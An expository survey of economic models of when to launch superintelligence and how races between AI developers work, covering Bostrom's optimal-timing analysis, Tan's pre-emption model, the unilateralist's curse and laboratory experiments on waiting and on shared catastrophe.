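In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases a case for speed on the interests of people who are already alive. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Bostrom thinks building it is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make, because 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He writes that one could equally maintain that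 "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about 0.07 per cent a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching it now would kill everyone. Launching then increases life expectancy if

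(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This go/no-go calculation compares launching now with never launching, although a patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon.

### How long to wait

Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting while AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024) extended it to include safety progress during a pause, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had not found the best pauses, and some pausing was in fact optimal for certain values.

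Bostrom describes a simpler timing rule, which Binder proposed in 2021. People should launch when the chance of a safe launch is growing at a proportional rate equal to the background hazard. To see how it works, suppose that the transition risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate k, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−kt). Until the launch, each person faces a background hazard m. If the years before the launch have no value in themselves, people should maximise their chance of living to see the launch and then surviving it:

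e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)).

This is highest when the transition risk has fallen to m/(m + k). If the risk is already lower, people should launch immediately.

Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years corresponds to an m of 2.5 per cent a year. Suppose the transition risk starts at 30 per cent. If k is 0.05, the risk falls by about 5 per cent of its value each year. The starting risk is already below the threshold of 33 per cent, so there is no reason to wait. If k is 0.5, the risk falls by 39 per cent a year, and people should wait about 3.7 years, until it is below 5 per cent. If k is 5, the risk falls by 99 per cent a year, and they should wait only about 0.8 years. The delay is longest at the middle rate because slow safety work reduces the risk too little to justify waiting, while fast safety work soon makes it low enough to launch.

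Bostrom's own model also counts the years before the launch, which changes the results only a little. His formula gives these delays in years:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
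| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Delays of more than about ten years are best only if the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. Even when a shorter delay is best, the risk at launch can be high. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its current level each year, the best time to launch is after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32 per cent.

Bostrom then adds discounting and quality of life to the same case. Discounting future years of life at 3 per cent a year lengthens the delay from 8.8 years to about 15, because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the delay falls to about 6 years, and if it is ten times as good, to about 5 months. But with the same discounting and rate of safety progress, people should still wait if the risk is above 52 per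 cent, however good life after the launch would be, because waiting gives them a better chance of reaching it.

Impatience can therefore lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. If life after the launch would be ten times as good, people who don't discount the future should wait about 8 years, while those who discount it at 3 per cent should wait only 5 months, because they mind the delay more.

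Many people would also value ten extra years less if they already expected to live for centuries. Few would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. Bostrom models this with a coefficient like Jones's γ, applied to years of life instead of consumption, and takes a value of 0.26 from health economics research. In the version where life after the launch is twice as good, this lengthens the delay from about 6 years to about 9.

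### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The analysis so far has assumed that developers can launch whenever they like and that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it is more realistic to separate the time before anyone can build a superintelligence from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. In the first period, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their own research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and after that a gradual slowdown.

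The simplified rule shows why this favours a late pause. Suppose the transition risk is 30 per cent and k is 0.05 before the system exists. The threshold is 33 per cent, which is above the risk, so there is no reason to slow down. When the system is ready, k jumps to 5 and the threshold drops to 0.5 per cent, so developers should stop and work on safety. Once k returns to 0.05, the threshold is 33 per cent again and they should launch. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his fuller model, the best pause usually lasts months or a few years. Speeding up the first period can even be worthwhile. In one case where superintelligence would become possible in five years by default, the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

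The advice depends on safety research progressing fastest at the end of development, which Bostrom argues is plausible but cannot demonstrate. It also requires developers to stop when launching is most tempting and rivals may be close behind.

Bostrom also models safety tests. When the system first exists, the developer thinks its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent. A test fails with a probability equal to the true risk. If the first test were immediate, a pass would lower the developer's average estimate from 50 per cent to about 20, and a failure would raise it to about 80. In this model, the developer should base the launch date on test results instead of fixing it in advance, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. Real tests would be less useful if a dangerous system could usually pass them.

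The background hazard could also change during the pause. Bostrom thinks that a sudden change would probably be a rise, because systems just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war, while new medicines need years of clinical trials. A higher hazard is a reason for a shorter pause.

He lists many ways a pause could do harm. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. It might move the work to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. If computer hardware kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. He therefore says his models do not, on their own, support any particular policy.

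### Counting people who do not yet exist

Bostrom limits the paper to a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves for later work an analysis from an impersonal view, which also counts people who might be born in the future. His earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) took the impersonal view and argued that every year of delay in settling the universe loses an enormous number of possible happy lives. It still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because the universe's resources will last for billions of years. Even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of them, while extinction loses everything. By his estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

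The 2026 paper does not contradict this, because the earlier paper also said that anyone who cares only about existing people has to balance those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe.

In the simplified model, an impersonal planner uses a different background hazard. Individual deaths do not end humanity, so the planner counts only the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1 per cent and the transition risk again starts at 30 per cent, the best delays are much longer:

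| Rate at which transition risk falls | Delay for existing people (m = 2.5%) | Delay for humanity's survival (m = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.05 | none | 55 years |
| k = 0.5 | 3.7 years | 10 years |
| k = 5 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

The two views conflict most when safety research is slow. When it is fast, even a planner who cares only about humanity's survival should launch within two years. The 55-year delay in the first row also depends on the world being fairly safe in the meantime. If the extinction risk from other causes were 1 per cent a year, the delay would fall to about 12 years.

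Under Binder's rule, people who face more danger than humanity as a whole would launch at a higher transition risk. If that risk falls at a rate of 0.1, a government that sees a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the risk reached about 9 per cent, while a planner for humanity with a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would wait until it was about 1 per cent. If researchers published a safety method that cut the risk from 12 per cent to 5, the government might therefore launch a system that it would otherwise have held back, even though the planner would still wait.

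### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One critic pointed out that a launch certain to kill just under 97 per cent of people would then pass the go/no-go calculation, as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, yet an equal chance of killing everyone seems even worse, since it could leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when life expectancy would rise, not whether the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead. His reply is a fair answer about the 97 per cent figure but a weaker defence of the later models, in which launching can still be the recommended choice at a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone.

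Other critics objected to the comparison with surgery because a patient agrees to an operation and bears the risk, whereas anyone who launches a superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would refuse. Bostrom recognises that the old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, and he thinks that giving priority to the worst off is a reason to go faster. That argument is about how to weigh people's interests, and it does not establish that anyone has consented. In reply to his critics, Bostrom said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account, and that he studies it separately because it may be part of a more plausible one.

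Several readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it mainly for illustration. The 97 per cent limit depends heavily on it, but the best delay barely changes with it. In the case with 50 per cent initial risk and 5 per cent yearly progress, raising life expectancy after the launch from 1,400 years to a million shortens the delay only from 8.8 years to 8.2. The figure matters more if the true gain is small. If a successful launch added just 20 years to people's lives, the best delay would be about 30 years.

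A more serious objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine could lower the death rate to the one Bostrom expects after a launch, the delay in the simplified model would grow from 3.7 years to almost 11, about the same as under the impersonal view. Bostrom accepts that progress against ageing would be a reason to wait longer. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he says, they might sensibly postpone the launch for 50 years. But he does not estimate how likely such progress is, so his main results apply to a world without it. They also leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

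People also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and may want their children to grow up, their culture to survive or humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that concerns for family members largely offset each other, because people who love their grandchildren have a reason to wait and people who love their parents have a reason to hurry. He also argues that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. His critics answer that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any.

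Even modest concern for future generations changes the result considerably. One reader suggested finding the latest launch date existing people would accept if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those who might come after them. In the case with 50 per cent initial risk and 5 per cent yearly progress, this lengthens the delay from about 9 years to about 22 and halves the risk at launch from 32 per cent to 16.

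## Models of competition between developers

All these launch dates depend on the assumption that one decision-maker controls the launch. A firm with the only licence to build a factory can wait for news and still build later, but if it has a rival, the rival may build first while it waits. Economists call this pre-emption, and the risk of it makes the option to build later worth less.

In the running example, adopting now is worth 10 and waiting one period for a perfect verdict is worth 56. Suppose that during the wait a rival adopts the untested technology with probability r, which is worth −20 to the decision-maker. Waiting is then worth

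(1 − r) × 56 + r × (−20) = 56 − 76r,

which is more than 10 as long as r is below about 0.61.

The value of being overtaken, −20, combines a shared harm with a partial benefit. If the technology is harmful, the decision-maker loses 200 even though the rival launched it. If it is safe, the decision-maker gets about 57 of the 100, perhaps as a customer or an imitator. With no share of the benefit, being overtaken would be worth −60, and waiting would be better only if r were below about 0.40. If the decision-maker kept its share of the benefit and the harm fell only on the rival, being overtaken would be worth +40, and waiting would be better however likely the rival was to move.

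### A race in which the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. The country that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets a share 1 − S of a prize V while the follower gets S. Otherwise each country loses D. The expected payoffs are

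leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss (1 − π)D is in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, D is 200, π is 0.7, I is 14 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is then worth −4 and following −60, so a country deploys even though it expects a loss. Raising D to 1,000 lowers these values to −244 and −300, but leading is still better by 56.

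Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 20 to about 106. Doubling D raises the upper limit to about 191 without changing the lower limit, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region. A planner who counted both countries' losses would require a prize of about 191 even at the original D.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a disaster too small to be final, would not stop the race by itself. It might convince both countries that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect their choice. It could even speed them up if each country thinks its own system is safer, because leading then has an extra benefit of D times the difference in safety. A country that gives its own system a 70 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 60 per cent gains 20 in this way, which is more than the cost of 14, so it would deploy even if the prize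 were worth nothing.

### What the result depends on

Tan compares leading with following, but not with both countries holding back. He defends this by saying that he is studying a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. In the running example's notation, he assumes that r is 1.

The size of the disaster matters again if r can be lower. Suppose both countries might hold back until safety research has raised π to 0.95, and each would then have an even chance of leading. If we ignore any loss from the delay, holding back together is worth 30.5 to each country, compared with −4 for leading now. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying now is below 38 per cent. That threshold rises to 60 per cent if D is 400 and to 81 per cent if D is 1,000. A warning shot that raised both countries' estimates of D could therefore slow the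 race, unless each was already almost certain that the other would go ahead.

Although Tan's model comes from the theory of investment, it does not calculate the value of the option to wait. Tan lets the prize fluctuate at random, but the fluctuations do not enter his thresholds, and he leaves valuing the option to later work. He also cites a 2002 model by Helen Weeds in which two competing firms both delay their research if its results are uncertain enough, so pre-emption does not always lead to a rush.

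### Making the leader pay or share

Tan proposes to restore the value of waiting by making the leader liable for an unsafe system, in addition to the loss it shares with everyone else. He finds that when the winner takes the whole prize, a liability of 2D would make a country wait as long as the planner would. The liability must equal both countries' losses because the leader's own loss no longer affects its decision.

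In the example this is 400. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller liability would still raise how large the prize must be before countries deploy. He thinks liability would work best for severe disasters that society survives.

The first draft, *The Suicide Region* (2025), used a different formula, in which the required liability fell to zero when the winner took everything. That draft had a weaker aim, to stop the leader deploying at an expected loss, but its equations give a liability of D in the winner-takes-all case. The 2D figure is also inconsistent with Tan's proposal. He wants a developer to forfeit its deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows, but his formula assumes it loses the deposit only if the system is unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D would be enough,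 which is 120 in the example instead of 400.

He also considers sharing the prize, such as through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner in advance to give away part of its gains. In the example, the follower would need to receive about 45 per cent. Both remedies require someone to enforce them against the leader, which is a serious difficulty in a model where the winner dominates everyone else. Tan notes that a leader might accept losing its deposit in exchange for dominance.

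### Caution as a handicap

In Tan's basic model, both countries' systems are equally safe at any given time, so neither can get ahead by being reckless. In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses its own level of caution, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus caution builds the first AI, and the probability that this AI causes a disaster is one minus the team's caution. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team would mind a rival building AI safely.

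"Racing to the Precipice" found that extra teams and extra enmity between them can increase the danger of an AI disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

Suppose two teams each have a skill equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither gains anything if the other wins. If neither team knows even its own skill, both choose a caution of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If everyone knows both skills, the weaker team abandons caution altogether, and the stronger team can be only as cautious as its lead in skill allows, so its caution equals its lead. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

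Good's theorem that free information cannot hurt a lone chooser does not extend to such races, because rivals respond to what they learn about each other. Discovering a lead of 0.6 can still make a team more careful, but in three quarters of these races the lead is less than 0.5. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes a larger difference to the chance of winning.

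In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, some team always finishes the race, and no team can pause or make a deal. Their finding about information concerns knowledge of rivals' skill. Learning that a rival is being careful could have the opposite effect, because it would reduce the need to cut corners.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Haste does not require rivalry. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider several actors who all want only the common good, any one of whom can act alone. If each follows its own judgment, the action will happen more often than it should, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. For example, suppose ten laboratories could each release a harmful technology, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

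1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding below their own estimates. Similarly, a laboratory could treat the restraint of nine others as evidence that it has been too hopeful.

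Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage actors from going ahead alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, by their own admission, the historical record does not clearly support it. The same arithmetic can also count against delay. If any of ten regulators could block a beneficial technology, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one would block it is also 65 per cent. In both cases the figure is lower if the actors rely on the same evidence, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

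### When each side would wait if the other did

Developers often defend racing by saying that if they do not build a system, someone worse will. This argument assumes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes that assumption.

Whether the running example is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the chance of harm. Suppose two developers face the same payoffs, and each has an even chance of being first if both wait for the verdict or both rush. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one developer.

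| Chance of harm | Adopt while the rival waits | Both wait | Both rush | Wait while the rival adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85 | 60 | 65 | 44 |
| 10% | 70 | 57 | 51 | 31 |
| 30% | 10 | 44 | −5 | −20 |

When the chance of harm is 5 per cent, both developers prefer rushing together to waiting together, so neither has a reason to stop the race. At 10 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which occurs only when the chance of harm is between about 7 and 16 per cent. At 30 per cent, each does best to wait if the other waits and to rush if the other rushes.

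*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a similar conclusion about two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. In their game, cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, though countries may still accelerate. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that adding cumulative existential risks to such a game could create the conditions for cooperation.

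At a 30 per cent chance of harm, each developer will wait only if it trusts the other to wait. If each wrongly believes that the other is about to rush, both will rush, and each will take the other's haste as proof that it was right. Experimenters have studied a related problem in groups that all lose if too few members hold back. Disagreement about the danger can also lead both developers to rush. A developer who puts the chance of harm at 5 per cent will rush whatever its rival does, and a rival who puts it at 30 per cent then does better to rush too. Abraham and colleagues exclude such disagreement by assuming that both countries see the same benefits and risks. They also assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, which rules out a lasting agreement not to build it.

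A developer that is far enough ahead can slow down without trusting anyone. If its lead is certain to last longer than the pause, r is zero. Even an uncertain lead may be enough. Suppose the rival needs two periods on average and has the same chance of finishing in each moment until it does. The chance of being overtaken during a one-period wait is then 39 per cent, and waiting is worth about 26. Waiting remains better than adopting now as long as the rival needs, on average, at least slightly more than one period. But each pause uses up some of the lead, and developers may disagree about its size, as Americans do about their lead over China.

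Tan expects that verification could let the leader concentrate on safety, if monitors of computer hardware and independent auditors confirmed that a rival was years from being able to deploy. He expects this to fail near the end of a race, when a lagging country would learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose and might respond by deploying an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize. Monitors would lower r directly if they also checked that every developer complied with a common limit, such as a speed limit set by a regulator.

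### Releasing in stages

Developers can choose options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that improves its products with cheap, easily reversed "patches" and with "pivots" to a new underlying model, which cost more and are harder to reverse. Only the firm observes its product's technical state, which drifts at random, and it makes a patch or a pivot when that state reaches one of two limits. The firm also controls how often it publishes results on performance and safety. If controlling publication is cheap enough, the firm does best to announce a short pause in publication when the state is near either limit.

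Reversibility is valuable in this model partly because firms borrow money. Debt can lead shareholders to mistime a change, but the loss in value is at most the expected present value of a new owner's cost of making the least reversible change after a takeover. If a new owner could make patches at no cost, debt would not affect the timing of patches. Buhai therefore recommends that regulators certify whether firms can roll back their systems.

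Certified rollback would help a regulator withdraw a faulty product, but it would not repair harm the product had already done. Buhai's measure of welfare includes the firm and its customers but not third parties. The silences would also leave outsiders with less safety information just before a major release, when they may need it most. Buhai suggests that regulators permit only short, pre-announced silences and keep different firms' silences from overlapping. He explains how to test the model against firms' announcements but has not yet collected the data, and he leaves competition between firms to future work.

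Competition could make reversible releases more attractive. In the running example, being able to withdraw a harmful technology quickly made adopting now worth only 1 less than waiting, so even a 2 per cent chance of being overtaken would make adopting now the better choice. But a developer might not withdraw a harmful product if its customers would then go to a rival. If it withdrew the product only half the time, adopting now would be worth 32.5, and would be better than waiting only if the chance of being overtaken was above about 31 per cent.

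## Laboratory experiments on waiting and on shared catastrophe

Theorems about waiting describe what a careful chooser should do. To test whether people do it, experimenters have given students choices simple enough that the best answer can be calculated, and measured how far the students fall short of it.

### Waiting for a better moment to invest

Under McDonald and Siegel's rule, a firm should put off an irreversible investment until the project is worth a certain multiple of its cost. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) tested whether ordinary people come close to following this rule, even though almost none of them could work it out. An earlier version of the paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007), gives the details.

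Sixty-nine undergraduates each played 80 paid rounds. In each round, a participant saw a project's cost and a moving line showing its value. The value started at the cost and moved up or down about five times a second, slightly more often up than down. The participant could click once to invest, and earned the difference between value and cost at that moment. But the opportunity could vanish at any time, and anyone who had not yet invested then earned nothing.

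People should wait for a higher value before investing when the value moves in larger steps, and accept a lower one when the opportunity is likely to vanish soon. The economists assigned each participant to one of four versions, which differed in the size of the steps, the chance that the opportunity would vanish and, slightly, how often the value rose. The table shows when participants should have invested in a project that cost 100 points, and when they did.

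| Version | Best value to invest at | Average in rounds 1–20 | Average in rounds 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps, vanishes sooner | 118 | 116 | 120 |
| Small steps, vanishes later | 149 | 126 | 137 |
| Large steps, vanishes sooner | 150 | 131 | 140 |
| Large steps, vanishes later | 180 | 148 | 180 |

These averages correct for the 56 per cent of rounds in which the opportunity vanished before the participant took it, since people who wait for a high value are the most likely to lose their chance.

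Participants did well from the start in the version that called for the least patience. In the others, they invested too early at first. With practice, they closed a little under half of the gap to the best value in the two middle versions. In the version that called for the most patience, their average reached the best value, but the standard deviation of their personal averages rose from 21 points in the first 20 rounds to 82 in the last 20, so some must have been waiting far too long while others still invested too soon.

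In the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, participants who had invested could keep watching the value until the opportunity vanished, so they could see what they would have earned by waiting. They learned from one round to the next, tending to hold out for more after investing too early and to settle for less after the opportunity vanished before they invested.

### Paying for more information

In that experiment, waiting gave the project time to gain value but revealed no hidden fact about it. *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2021) studies a choice more like the running example, in which people can pay to find out more about something that is already true or false.

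A computer chose one of two urns, and 162 students had to guess which. One urn held six white balls and four black, and the other held four white and six black. Every two seconds the computer drew a ball, showed it and put it back. Each draw cost the student 10 cents, 50 cents or 1 Australian dollar, depending on the student's group. A correct guess was worth 20 dollars. Each student played 80 rounds and received the winnings from one of them.

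To maximise expected winnings, a student should stop once one colour leads by a certain number of balls.

| Price of a ball | Best lead to stop at | Confidence at that lead | Balls needed on average | Balls drawn on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 5 | 88% | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| 50 cents | 2 | 69% | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 1 dollar | 1 | 60% | 1 | 4.2 |

Students therefore stopped too early when information was cheap and too late when it was expensive. Descamps and colleagues estimate that these mistakes cost the students 10 to 25 per cent of what they could have earned. With practice, students who paid 50 cents or a dollar moved closer to the best rule, but those who paid 10 cents did not improve. Presenting a wrong guess as a loss instead of a missed gain made no significant difference.

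In the published version, the economists attribute this pattern to random errors in how people judge their options. This makes sense because someone who ought to watch 19 balls has many chances to stop by mistake, while someone who ought to watch one can hardly err except by watching too many. It would also fit the investment experiment, in which people were most impatient where the best plan required the most patience. If this explanation is right, people have no general preference for haste or delay. With a new technology, they would be likely to cut short an informative test with few drawbacks and to prolong a harmful delay that teaches little.

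### Paying to keep doors open

People will pay to keep options open even when they have little or nothing to gain from them, as Shin and Ariely found in *Keeping Doors Open* (2004).

Participants in the experiments had a fixed number of mouse clicks to use in three rooms on a screen. A click inside a room paid a small random sum, while moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. For some participants, the doors to the other rooms shrank with every click, and a door disappeared for good if they ignored it for 15 clicks.

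In the first experiment, 157 participants each had 100 clicks to use in three rooms, which all paid 3 cents a click on average. The best plan was to pick any room and stay there. When the doors were permanent, participants moved between rooms about 7 times and earned 8 per cent less than they would have under the best plan. When doors could disappear, they moved about 17 times and earned 14 per cent less. Shin and Ariely accept that some of this movement was sensible exploration, because nobody had told the participants what the rooms paid.

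In the second experiment, Shin and Ariely told some participants that all the rooms had the same average payoff, and the threat of disappearance still increased movement. In the third, a charge of 3 cents a move reduced movement somewhat, but people whose doors could disappear still moved more than twice as often as the others. Shin and Ariely say the charge doubled the cost of a move, but they list an average payoff of 10 cents a click for that experiment, which would make the increase only 30 per cent. The result is therefore weak evidence that people ignore the price of keeping options open.

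In the fourth experiment, some participants could bring back a vanished door for free, so they lost no flexibility when it disappeared. They still moved about 10 times, compared with 6 times for people with permanent doors and 13 for people whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that people mainly dislike seeing an option disappear, and care less about being able to use it. The experiment had only 91 people in five groups, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

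This dislike could make delay more appealing than its option value justifies, if people think of adoption as giving up other options. It could equally make them hurry, if someone persuades them that the chance to lead in a new technology is about to disappear.

### When the remedy can kill

A regulator may have to choose between a technology that will kill some people and a background hazard that will kill more. In the first experiment in *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), 53 undergraduates considered an imaginary disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but can itself be fatal. They gave the highest vaccine death rate they thought a government should accept in a compulsory programme. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 would reduce total deaths, but only 9 per cent of the students accepted a rate of 9 or more in 10,000, and 23 per cent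 would accept no vaccine deaths.

The answer that saves the most lives was at one end of the scale, so careless answers would also look like reluctance. But carelessness cannot explain why 47 per cent of the students accepted a rate of 9 when the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. Many of them were evidently troubled that the ordinary vaccine would kill children who would otherwise have lived. Ritov and Baron call this omission bias, a tendency to treat harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from failing to act.

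Missing information made the reluctance stronger. In a second experiment, students would on average vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed no more than 5.5 in 10,000. The limit fell to about 4.4 when they learned that only some children were susceptible to the side effects and that no test could identify them, and to 3.2 when they also learned that the cause was a chemical in the body. The overall risk was the same in every case. Learning that a similar unidentifiable group was at risk from the disease had no significant effect. So the students held back because of information they could never obtain, which is no reason to wait under Bernanke's principle.

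It is debatable whether this reluctance is a mistake. Ritov and Baron argue that every child has a better chance of survival with the vaccine, so each would want it. Some of their students felt they would be more responsible for a death from a vaccine they had chosen than for one from disease. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that such studies are evidence of omission bias.

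The choices were hypothetical, but a later survey linked similar answers to real behaviour. According to MPR News' *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (2015), parents who objected to the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus would accept, on average, only 2.4 vaccine deaths per 10,000 to prevent 10 deaths from flu. The finding is harder to apply to regulators, because Ritov and Baron report that people in positions of responsibility are sometimes biased towards acting instead.

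### A shared catastrophe at an uncertain threshold

In all these experiments one person decides alone, whereas rival developers or governments may have to hold back together. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied groups that suffer a common disaster if their members do too little to prevent it.

Five hundred students in Germany played a game in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five versions. Each student could put up to 20 chips into a common pool. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost 1 euro each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost 15 euros. Students first announced how many chips they would contribute, then chose privately and did not have to keep to what they had announced.

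When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, the best plan was for each member to contribute 15. Everyone would then finish with 32.50 euros, including a starting sum, compared with 16 euros if nobody contributed. In the other versions, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere within a range, and the best plan was still to contribute enough to guarantee safety.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Members who contributed at least what they pledged |
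|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second version, the other six groups each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the disaster. In the third and fourth, every group suffered it. In the fifth, one group had about a 7 per cent chance of avoiding it, and the rest had no chance.

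The economists had predicted a sudden change of this kind. Suppose the rest of the group has done its share, and one member considers withholding the last chip. The member would save 95 cents, which is the price of the chip minus the 5 cents it pays back. If the range is 10 chips wide, withholding the chip raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points and costs the member 1.50 euros in expectation, so it is better to contribute. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected cost is only 75 cents, and the member does better to keep the money. The dividing line is a range of

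15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips.

By the same formula, doubling the loss to 30 euros would move the line to 31.6 chips, and players could then sustain cooperation in the third and fourth versions too. In Tan's model, by contrast, a larger disaster does not slow the race.

Barrett and Dannenberg found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that groups can cooperate when they are unsure how bad a disaster would be, as long as they know the threshold that triggers it. A later paper, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reports that other experiments also found that an uncertain threshold reduces cooperation, but that groups facing one still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

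These results are discouraging for voluntary restraint over a technology that becomes dangerous at some unknown level of development. The parties could agree that a catastrophe lies ahead, and on how severe it would be, and still go too far. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks scientists can never reduce the uncertainty about climate thresholds to nearly zero. He and Dannenberg therefore recommend enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty.

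### Decisions that governments make only once

Students in the investment and urn experiments had 80 rounds to improve, but a government may have only one chance to decide on a technology that nobody can withdraw. The early rounds are therefore the better guide to what governments would do without expert help. The threshold game is closer to a single decision, since each group played it for money only once, after five practice rounds. But governments, unlike the students, can negotiate for years and punish those who break their promises.

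The stakes were also tiny. In the threshold game, players received a starting sum, so they could not lose their own money. A real catastrophe would be a much stronger deterrent, but restraint would also require giving up much more. The dividing line depends on the ratio between these two losses, so it would not move if both were a million times larger.

A more serious limit is that the experimenters told participants either the odds or enough information for a best choice to be calculated. Under deep uncertainty, there is no agreed best choice to compare people's decisions with. The experiments can therefore reveal habits that might mislead a regulator, but not whether regulators facing unknown odds wait too long or not long enough.

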